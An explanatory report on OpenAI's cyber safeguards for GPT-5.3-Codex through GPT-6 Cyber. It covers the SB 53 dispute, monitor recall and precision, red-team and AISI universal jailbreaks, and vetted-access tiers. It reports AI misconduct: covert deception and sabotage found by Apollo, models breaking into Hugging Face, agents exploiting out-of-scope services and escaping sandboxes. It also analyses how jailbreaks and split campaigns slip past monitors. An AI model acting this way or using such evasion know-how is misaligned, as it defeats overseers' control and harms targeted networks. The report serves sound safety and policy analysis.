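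The High label could also become uninformative. Any later model that is at least as capable will pass the same three tests, so OpenAI will be unable to rule out High for that model either, and the tests will no longer distinguish a model that is barely High from one far beyond it. This is a good reason to build harder tests, such as a cyber range with active defenders, but it would not have justified releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards.

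### Internal use and long-range autonomy

OpenAI's staff also use its models, so a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, could do harm inside the company. If it were also skilled at hacking, it might be able to copy itself out of OpenAI's systems or sabotage research.

OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against misalignment in "large-scale internal deployment" of a High cyber model. Five months before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI began monitoring how its models behaved in internal use. But it conceded that this monitoring was asynchronous, meaning it did not check actions before they took effect, and that it would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use.

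OpenAI argued that the framework didn't require such safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence the model had enough autonomy.

The framework sets out each risk and its safeguards separately. The phrase "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appears in the description of the risk, but the list of safeguards contains no such condition, which favours OpenAI's critics. A separate entry on long-range autonomy gives OpenAI some support. There, OpenAI proposes a misalignment safeguards report for models that have High capability in any area. This entry would add little for cyber models if High cyber capability always required these safeguards. The framework also accepts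 a lack of autonomous capability as one argument that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm, though OpenAI would have to support that argument with evidence.

OpenAI's evidence was limited. It admitted that it had no robust test of long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Other results in the system card were mixed. Irregular's unsuccessful runs often ended because the model had asked for hints or given up, contrary to its instructions, and Irregular had to restart it. That suggests limited autonomy. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. OpenAI wrote that the range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

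OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as having High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, yet it acted as though the model lacked long-range autonomy, which it could not robustly measure either. The two capabilities overlap. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for a High-level threat, without human direction, and gives a cyberattack as its example. That is close to automating a whole operation, which OpenAI had said it could not rule out. Long-range autonomy also includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, but this difference is a narrow basis for treating one capability as possible and the other as absent.

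OpenAI also argued that the model showed little tendency to misbehave. Its internal monitoring suggested this, as did tests by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. Apollo found low but non-zero rates of covert deceptive behaviour. It also found that GPT-5.3-Codex was better than earlier models at sabotage when testers told it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments of that kind.

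### The complaint under California law

The dispute had legal consequences because SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required.

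The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher that presents the Midas Project's findings, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

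OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the model had completed its full testing and governance process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy, based on the proxy tests and internal experts' judgement. The state attorney general, who can seek civil penalties under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project's public claim of a violation was therefore an unproven allegation.

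On the wording alone, the critics have the better argument, because the list of required safeguards contains no exception for models without long-range autonomy. But a court might give weight to the framework's stated reason for the safeguards, which mentions autonomy. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company choose its own safety plan and change it as needed. OpenAI could have avoided much of the dispute by writing the autonomy condition into its framework before releasing the model. Instead, it explained on the day of the release what it had meant.

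Gallagher puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company she says is valued at $730 billion. She also sees a conflict of interest in this self-regulation. She cites Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy and described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. OpenAI accepted the High label despite any such pressure, but its finding on autonomy meant that it did not have to apply the safeguards for internal use.

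The argument resumed in July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the models had apparently operated independently for days. Johnston said that they clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The models' behaviour makes OpenAI's earlier defence hard to reuse for the newer models, though it does not show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

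The July incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed the law but later asked the state to strengthen it.

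## How the GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards work, and what testing found

The High label required OpenAI to protect GPT-5.3-Codex against misuse by its customers. OpenAI trained the model to withhold dangerous help, used a monitor to check prompts, tool calls and answers, and acted against accounts that repeatedly triggered it.

Suppose a user asks the model to find an unknown flaw in the file-sharing program that Marlow Freight runs and to write a working exploit for it. The user could be a thief or a security tester the firm hired.

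### Three classes of request

OpenAI sorts cyber requests into three classes, which it uses both to train the model and to run the monitor.

| Class | What it covers | Example at Marlow Freight |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker | Explaining how administrator accounts work |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, vulnerability research by an AI agent, large-scale scanning, or attack tools aimed at hardened systems | Finding the flaw and writing the exploit |
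| Harmful action | Unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, including credential theft, data theft, working malware and chained exploitation | Copying the payroll records out of the firm |

The exploit request falls in the middle class. If the user also asked the model to run the exploit on the firm's server and then move on to the payroll machine, the correct class would depend on whether Marlow Freight had agreed, which the model cannot check.

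OpenAI had concluded that it should assess whole campaigns instead of single actions, but the monitor applies these classes to one response at a time. Detecting a campaign therefore depends on how OpenAI combines the labels on each account's responses.

### Refusals and safe completions

OpenAI trained the model to answer low-risk requests in full. When a request involves harmful actions, the model should refuse operational help or steer the user away from them. For high-risk dual-use requests, it should give a "safe completion", the most helpful answer it can give without the high-risk information. For example, it might explain how to review the file-sharing program's code and which kinds of flaw are common, but leave out the exploit.

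Partial help is more useful to the hired tester than a refusal, but the thief gets the same help. The model may also give more than partial help, since another passage in the system card describes it as completing dual-use requests and holding back only on unauthorised, destructive actions.

OpenAI tested this training on difficult requests from real use and on synthetic ones that covered rarer situations. Some test cases were long exchanges in which the model used tools. OpenAI later reported policy compliance of 95.2% on the real requests and 97.0% on the synthetic ones. OpenAI chose hard cases, so failures are probably rarer in ordinary use, but an attacker would also look for hard cases.

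### The two-tier monitor

If the model does write the exploit, the monitor might still catch it. A fast topical classifier checks whether content is related to cybersecurity. If it is, the system passes it to a "safety reasoner", a reasoning model that decides which of the three classes it belongs to. OpenAI had already used this arrangement for biological risks.

A monitor's recall is the share of violating items it flags, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI set the topical classifier to reach at least 90% recall on data resembling ordinary traffic, so up to a tenth of cyber content might never reach the safety reasoner. The classifier would probably recognise a plain request for an exploit but might miss one that looked like routine programming.

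OpenAI tested the safety reasoner separately, on harder material.

| Material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

At these rates, 1,000 violating prompts would yield 778 correct flags, 222 misses and about 1,319 false alarms, because only 37.1% of flags are correct. For 1,000 violating responses, the reasoner would catch 888 and raise about 2,797 false alarms. OpenAI deliberately accepted the false alarms, preferring to interrupt some harmless work rather than miss dangerous requests.

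OpenAI built the test from jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version of the monitor and from borderline cases between low-risk and high-risk dual use, so it does not represent ordinary traffic. Recall should be higher in daily use, where most violating requests are probably easier to recognise.

Precision on ordinary traffic could be higher or lower, because harmless requests would be easier to recognise but also far more numerous. Suppose one in 1,000 cyber requests violates the policy, and the monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A million requests would then produce 950 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, a precision of less than 9%. The system card gives no precision figure for ordinary traffic, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless requests the monitor flags for each violation it catches.

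### Rerouting to a weaker model

A flag did not necessarily stop the exploit from reaching the user. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company looked for suspicious patterns across each GPT-5.3-Codex user's activity and moved users who showed them to a less capable model. Logged-in users had the full model by default, but those who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep it.

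The weaker model was GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected to reroute only a very small portion of traffic and began adding notices to its software to tell users when they were rerouted. Users could report a mistake or regain access to the stronger model by joining the vetted-access programme. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme would not suit everyone and planned to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests.

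Unlike blocking, rerouting lets a programmer whom the monitor has wrongly flagged keep working. It also lets an attacker keep working, so the weaker model's skill matters. GPT-5.2 Thinking passed seven of the 11 older scenarios on OpenAI's cyber range, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed ten. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex. If flagged users received that version of GPT-5.2, they lost some ability to carry out long attacks, but perhaps not much.

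### Strikes and human review

OpenAI also uses a strike system to add up each account's risk over time. Flagged sessions go through further automated analysis, and human reviewers examine some of the high-risk cases. The review covers the harm the activity could cause and the user's apparent intent. OpenAI can then warn the user, restrict access to the most capable models, or suspend or ban the account.

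Account review can reveal a pattern that a single response would not. A request for an exploit is ambiguous, but the same user may later ask how to read stolen password files and delete a server's logs. OpenAI still calls account enforcement a coarse tool, because a professional tester might ask for all of these things in a normal week.

Many people use OpenAI's models through another company's software. If that company labels each request with an identifier for the end user, OpenAI can act against one person. *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI's guide to the safeguards on its later cyber models, says that without these identifiers OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation, so one malicious user could cause everyone else to lose access. Customers can appeal if they need access back before the seven-day restriction ends.

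Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, also ran the model's commands in a sandbox, with network access off by default. These limits protected users from the model's mistakes, but did little to restrain a user who wanted to attack someone, because users could approve commands outside the sandbox and turn on network access.

### What the red-teamers found

Red-teamers spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat the safety reasoner and find its weaknesses, in two campaigns that OpenAI ran between December 2025 and January 2026. They worked with earlier models, GPT-5.2 Thinking and then GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI set the reasoner to block every prompt or response it labelled high-risk or harmful. This setting appears stricter than the launched product, which mainly took action against accounts.

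Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, meaning methods that would work on all six forbidden requests OpenAI supplied. They submitted 21 methods, of which six worked on every request and another 14 on at least four. That averages about 229 hours for each complete universal jailbreak, but OpenAI observed that the more skilled groups succeeded faster, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported no universal jailbreaks.

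In the other campaign, red-teamers spent 2,151 hours looking for content that the reasoner should have blocked. They submitted 279 reports, and expert labellers confirmed 132 of them as misses, about one for every 16 hours of work. Because the red-teamers reported only cases they thought the reasoner had missed, the share of reports confirmed (47%) doesn't measure how often it misses violations.

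OpenAI acknowledged that the reasoner needed further strengthening against attack, but thought the results also showed that getting past it took a lot of effort. OpenAI did not delay the release to fix the jailbreaks.

AISI's result suggests that jailbreaking the model takes less effort. In about 10 hours of manual work, AISI developed a universal jailbreak that scored 0.778 pass@200, meaning that it succeeded on 77.8% of the forbidden requests when AISI could try each one up to 200 times. (The reasoner's recall is also 77.8%, by coincidence.) If every request were equally difficult, each try would have about a 0.75% chance of success, and a success would take 133 tries on average. In reality, the jailbreak probably worked quickly on some requests and not at all on others.

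An attacker can automate retries, so a low success rate per try is a weak barrier by itself. But strikes should catch more than a hundred suspicious tries from one account, and an attack with 32 steps that each needed 133 tries would take more than 4,000. OpenAI describes AISI's test as covering the model with its safety reasoner and mentions no account bans, so the result does not show whether an attacker could have made that many tries.

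### Whether later safeguards are stronger

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking a month later, it stopped rerouting cyber requests and began blocking individual messages for customers without vetted access whose data it had agreed not to retain. For other customers, it continued to monitor activity and act against accounts afterwards. With GPT-5.5, in April, OpenAI also blocked anyone outside the vetted programme from using agents for large-scale vulnerability research and from developing chained exploits.

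AISI still found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 after six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model used tools. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI reported that the final set-up blocked all the serious jailbreaks its other outside testers had found and verified.

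GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, brought larger changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers, which monitor the internal activity of the family's two stronger models, Sol and Terra, as they generate an answer. If the activity suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

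AISI found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one before release, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar methods.

These times do not prove that the safeguards failed to improve. AISI had more practice by July, and OpenAI let it see the exact policy, the reasoner's chain of thought and the classifiers' labels in real time, none of which an ordinary attacker would see. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* suggests that safeguards can improve a great deal. It describes a 40-fold difference, for certain categories of malicious request, in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. But AISI also found vulnerabilities in every system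 it had tested.

OpenAI's own tests show more progress. The table gives the share of difficult requests on which each model followed the cyber policy, before any monitor intervened.

| Model | Requests from real use | Synthetic requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 99.8% |

On requests from real use, failures fell from 4.8% to 1.9%, after rising to 7.2% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI later reported a bigger gain on a separate set of cyber jailbreak tests, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also improved the safeguards' ability to use context from several conversations, which might help them recognise a long attack.

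Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI also used software to search for universal jailbreaks. The search took the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. OpenAI tested the best jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. Early safeguards reduced the attacker's success to 10.0%, and further changes reduced it to zero. OpenAI can therefore close a gap it knows about, but AISI's results show that the search missed some.

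The monitor's figures are harder to compare because they measure different things. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the whole system caught 80.6% of cyber violations in a difficult test. The GPT-5.3-Codex figures covered only the safety reasoner, on different examples. OpenAI also says that Sol's safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It admits that they also interrupt harmless users, and it lets people retry a blocked request on a weaker model. But it gives no precision figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the extra blocking is justified.

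### Can imperfect layers be enough together?

OpenAI accepted that people might discover new universal jailbreaks after it released GPT-5.3-Codex. It still judged the risk low enough for release because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people who used one would still face detection and enforcement, and OpenAI could quickly fix publicly discovered ones through its bug bounty (which pays people to report flaws) and its rapid response.

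Several weak safeguards can combine into a strong one. If three safeguards each missed 20% of attacks independently, only 0.8% of attacks would get past all three. But if they all missed the same attacks, 20% would get through.

The GPT-5.6 results suggest that the monitor's mistakes on prompts and responses overlap a lot. OpenAI reports that it caught 74.9% of violating cyber prompts and 79.8% of violating responses. If the mistakes were independent, the monitor should have caught about 95% of violations in either the prompt or the response. OpenAI reports an overall figure of 80.6% but does not define "overall". If it means that the monitor flagged either the prompt or the response, checking both added less than one percentage point to checking responses alone.

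Account enforcement shares this weakness because it depends partly on the safety reasoner's flags. A jailbreak that hides harmful content from the reasoner also prevents those flags. OpenAI is more likely to catch someone still developing a jailbreak than someone who already has a working one, because failed attempts may be flagged. The rapid fixes have a similar limit, because a criminal gang has little reason to publish its method.

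The best argument for OpenAI's position, made in the GPT-5.6 system card, is that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would have to put in rapidly increasing effort. If one failure ended the attack, jailbreaks that each worked 95% of the time would get the attacker through 100 turns only about 0.6% of the time. A monitor that often misses individual requests could therefore still stop a long attack, as long as no single jailbreak works throughout.

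The layers can also be worthwhile without stopping every attacker. The less skilled red-teamers, who tested the safety reasoner with earlier models, reported no universal jailbreaks, which suggests that the safeguards could stop many amateurs. The safeguards offer much less protection against a gang with a few people as capable as AISI's testers.

### The remaining risks in a long campaign

OpenAI lists six remaining risks:

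- imprecise monitoring, which can delay the discovery of real attackers
- attackers who obtain vetted access
- attackers who split a campaign into harmless-looking requests
- failed identity checks and banned users who return under new names
- disagreement among experts over borderline labels
- undiscovered universal jailbreaks

Universal jailbreaks are much more valuable in long campaigns, because an attack with hundreds of turns needs a method that keeps working, not a trick that yields a single forbidden answer. AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 worked on longer tasks. Splitting an attack into smaller requests also becomes easier as the attack gets longer, since more of its steps, such as listing the machines on a network, look like ordinary administration. OpenAI describes this risk as under-studied.

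Failures in identity checks can also do more damage over a long campaign. Someone who stole a vetted account could use it at every stage, although OpenAI would still be monitoring it. A banned attacker who had saved the harness's notes could resume from the same point with a new account, so the ban might delay them by only a few hours. Disputed labels matter less in a long campaign, because it produces many labels and OpenAI needs only some of them to be clear.

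A long campaign gives both OpenAI and the target network's defenders more chances to notice it. A monitor with only an independent 20% chance of catching each of 30 violating responses would catch at least one about 99.9% of the time. That advantage largely disappears if a universal jailbreak hides all 30 in the same way.

Imprecise monitoring could also remove the advantage, because reviewers may have to work through thousands of false flags before they reach a correct one. A day's delay might not have mattered much when people carried out every step of an intrusion. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, so a reviewer who reached the flag a day later would probably be too late.

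## OpenAI's less restricted models for vetted defenders

The security tester Marlow Freight hired needs the exploit that GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards block. For such cases, OpenAI checks who the tester is and then relaxes some of the safeguards. It began doing this on 5 February 2026, the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex. By November, it was offering selected customers a model that it rated Critical for cyber risk and had trained to refuse far fewer security requests.

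### From one pilot to two tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the first scheme, a pilot for people who do potentially high-risk security work. OpenAI acknowledged that restrictions meant to prevent harm had long hindered legitimate work. It also expected many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and wanted defenders to have its best models first.

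Members of the pilot still had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, which prohibited using the models to steal data, create or deploy malware, or carry out destructive or unauthorised tests. Security teams that needed a more permissive model could ask to join a separate, invitation-only programme.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user without vetted access asked GPT-5.5 for a proof of concept (code that demonstrates a flaw) for a published vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. A defender might want this code to check that a fix works. OpenAI's system flagged the chat as a possible cybersecurity risk and suggested that the user apply to the programme.

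OpenAI also trained separate models for security work. GPT-5.4-Cyber, released in April, refused fewer legitimate requests and could analyse compiled programs without their source code, according to AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic’s Mythos for cybersecurity*. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber in May and the full version in June, when CyberMaterial reported that about 30 partners had access.

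In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, within Daybreak, its programme for defenders.

| Access | Who qualifies | What OpenAI relaxes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any customer | Nothing | Refusal training, blocking, monitoring and account enforcement |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved people and organisations doing authorised defensive work | The outer screening that blocks requests to general-purpose models | The model's own refusals, monitoring and usage rules |
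| Daybreak Red | Approved users whose authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming | Most of the model's refusals as well, through specially trained cyber models | Monitoring, usage rules and some limits on high-risk help |

OpenAI recommends Blue for most defenders. It covers jobs such as reviewing code, analysing malware and responding to an intrusion. The tester at Marlow Freight would need Red to get a working exploit reliably.

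### Which requests become possible

OpenAI measured the difference with a set of requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits, bypassing logins and gaining administrator rights. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% through Blue. Removing the outer screening made almost no difference because Sol's own refusal training stopped nearly all of the requests. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the new model for Red customers, completed 95.0%.

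Blue can still be useful, since much defensive work involves finding flaws without exploiting them. Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, describes how Max Justicz, a start-up founder and security hobbyist, used Sol through Blue to look for flaws in code he had examined years earlier. After two hours, Sol found one that could let attackers take control of servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. The Debian Project, which maintains the code, fixed the flaw.

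Red allows much more. In another of OpenAI's examples, the request was for a Mac program that gets past password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to a website, so a thief could use such a program to take over accounts. A red team might need it to show a client what an intruder could steal. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied, while GPT-5.5-Cyber and both versions of Sol refused.

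### How OpenAI checks users

In both Daybreak tiers, OpenAI verifies users' identities, applies account security measures, monitors use, restricts users to approved purposes and requires them to attest legally that they will follow the conditions. The identity check can be light. Justicz told Fernholz that he joined Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence.

Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités* reports that the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, spent months asking OpenAI for access before the EU obtained it in July. By contrast, OpenAI announced that it would approve every verified US government entity for Blue, including state, local and tribal governments, under an agreement that began in October.

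To protect against stolen accounts, OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware security keys since 1 September. Logging in requires the physical key, so a stolen password is not enough. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from approved networks by default, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

None of these checks shows that Marlow Freight hired the tester. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and it monitors GPT-6 Cyber for actions outside that permission. This could catch a model that moves onto another company's server. But if a dishonest user lists Marlow Freight's payroll server as an authorised target, the model can attack it without exceeding the stated permission.

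Customers control some of the other protections. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak users of Codex to turn on auto-review, which checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. In August, OpenAI encouraged the use of auto-review through default settings and prompts in the software but did not require it.

### Whether the cyber models have more skill

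Fewer refusals alone would raise the cyber models' scores, but OpenAI's results suggest that the models have also gained some skill, though unevenly.

GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working exploit, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. But CyberMaterial attributes the 81.8% to the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. If both accounts are right, the preview scored the same as GPT-5.5 on CyberGym, and the gain came from later training.

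GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on some tests and worse on others. OpenAI used Sol through Blue for the comparison, so the outer screening did not affect the results, although Sol's own refusals might have. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and at finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. It did worse on a test that included writing vulnerability reports. OpenAI thinks this is because its reports were sometimes shorter and less detailed. It also did worse on ExploitBench, where the model has 300 turns to develop a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns.

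Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* says the new model beat OpenAI's others on every task, but OpenAI's account contradicts this. The general-purpose model may be the better choice for a defender who wants a clear report or has a limited budget.

Sol is also good at long attacks. OpenAI says Sol completed The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts, so the general-purpose model already had much of this skill before OpenAI trained the cyber version.

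GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI released on 5 November, shows clearer gains. It found 40.3% of the weaknesses in a test on web applications, compared with 32% for Astra, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

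On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks and failed only one, so the test probably has about 20. Astra, used through Blue, refused all of them. This result mainly shows that Red customers can get help that Blue customers cannot. It doesn't show how well Astra would have done if it had tried.

Scores from different announcements are hard to compare. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym in June, while OpenAI reported 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber in November, even though it had said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on this test. OpenAI had introduced a new version of the test environment by then, which may explain the lower score. GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% is therefore best compared with the 32.1% from the same announcement.

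All of these scores come from OpenAI, and International Business Times Australia notes that independent verification of GPT-6 Cyber's results is limited.

### Keeping the model within its permission

A model with few refusals can cause trouble even for an honest customer. The tester at Marlow Freight might give it permission to attack the payroll server, and it might break into a server belonging to the firm's accountants because that looks like an easier route. The risk became harder to dismiss after the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved OpenAI models running with reduced cyber refusals. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not one of them.

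OpenAI tests whether a model stays within its permitted scope by placing a vulnerable service outside that scope and recording whether the model exploits it. Without special safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber exploited the service in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did not exploit it in any run.

This is a large improvement, but it may not carry over fully to real work. The Vanguard USA reports that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of the July incident. The model may therefore be better at avoiding situations that resemble its training than at respecting limits in general. An agent working for days on a customer's network will also meet ambiguous cases, such as a server that two companies share.

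OpenAI recommends that customers run cyber agents in a sandbox, but its own research shows that a sandbox alone is not enough. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several vulnerabilities to escape from isolated virtual environments. OpenAI then patched software and tightened its network restrictions.

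OpenAI also limits requests that could severely harm critical infrastructure. It tested its protections with Dragos, a company that secures industrial systems, using requests that escalated from exploring a network to extracting sensitive data and taking unauthorised actions on devices. In a mock power plant that Dragos provided, a model found two previously unknown flaws in software for managing protective relays, the devices that cut off power when something goes wrong. OpenAI refined its safeguards afterwards.

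### Evidence that defenders benefit

OpenAI cites a November report by ENISA and CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, on a review of 27 software projects. Reviewers used several frontier models, including OpenAI models accessed through Daybreak. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the potential issues the review found and confirmed 95% as genuine.

A low rate of false alarms matters because maintainers have to investigate every report. But the 95% covers only the issues they assessed, which may have been the more convincing ones. It also doesn't measure how many flaws the models missed, or how many of the confirmed issues an attacker could use. The figure combines results from different companies' models, so it doesn't measure the performance of OpenAI's models alone. Nor does it separate restricted from unrestricted models, so it cannot show that defenders needed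 special access to find these flaws.

The EU cybersecurity bodies ENISA and CERT-EU confirmed that an OpenAI model had helped them find four flaws, according to Clubic. The most serious was in Vulnerability-Lookup, a program for tracking software flaws. It did not check whether an account-recovery link had already been used, so an attacker could have reused one to take over an account. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI models to help find six flaws in MikroTik router software. Its researchers directed the work and tested the findings on real systems. OpenAI reports that CERT Polska also confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped attacks the team had already observed.

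The Firefox results are more impressive because Mozilla, which develops the browser, judged the severity itself. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla classified as high severity. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox, said the model found them after several generations of frontier models had already helped secure the code.

OpenAI's largest study examined the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on Android phones and many of the world's servers. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* describes the procedure:

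1. Agents divided up the code and found more than 2,300 possible flaws within 12 hours.
2. Other agents wrote code to trigger each flaw and reproduced 1,724 of them. The whole process took 30 hours.
3. Agents developed 1,169 working exploits that gave an ordinary user greater privileges.
4. OpenAI removed duplicates and false positives, which left 948 distinct flaws.
5. The system produced patches, and OpenAI's researchers reviewed the exploits and patches before contacting the maintainers.

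At Marlow Freight, one of these flaws might let an intruder with access to a clerk's account on a Linux machine gain administrator rights. The study cost about $1.21 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw, but an attacker with the same model would need to find only one flaw.

CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the 948 flaws (62%) were previously unknown. These cost about $2,060 each. ETV Bharat reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited only 166 flaws with the same testing system, though refusals may account for part of the difference. TechRadar calls the results important but says OpenAI's report reads partly like marketing for its upcoming model.

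### The argument that restrictions hinder defenders

Defenders who follow the rules have to apply for access to OpenAI's less restricted models. Security professionals told Fernholz that this puts them at a disadvantage, because criminals can use open-weight models with the refusals removed.

The problem is worse in an emergency, when someone responding to an intrusion may need a model to analyse the attacker's code or predict the next step, and a classifier may mistake this for an attack. Alex Goller of Illumio, a security vendor, told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the July incident, and that Blue solves this problem. Goller doesn't work for Hugging Face, but his point is plausible. Blue would help only a company that already had access when an attack began, or could get it within hours. A firm like Marlow Freight, which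 has no security department, might not know that it needed to apply.

Approved users can also lose capability without warning. Justicz thinks OpenAI recently "nerfed" Blue, making it worse at finding vulnerabilities. He may be wrong about the cause, since the quality of a model's answers varies, but defenders have little way to check. European agencies face a further problem because they rely on an American supplier. Vincent Strubel, who heads France's cybersecurity agency, told Clubic that certifying cloud services cannot guarantee access to the technology if a government blocks its export.

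Cost is another barrier. Justicz spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and tokens to find several exploits, which is a lot for a volunteer who maintains free software. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to support defenders of critical infrastructure and scans some open-source projects for free.

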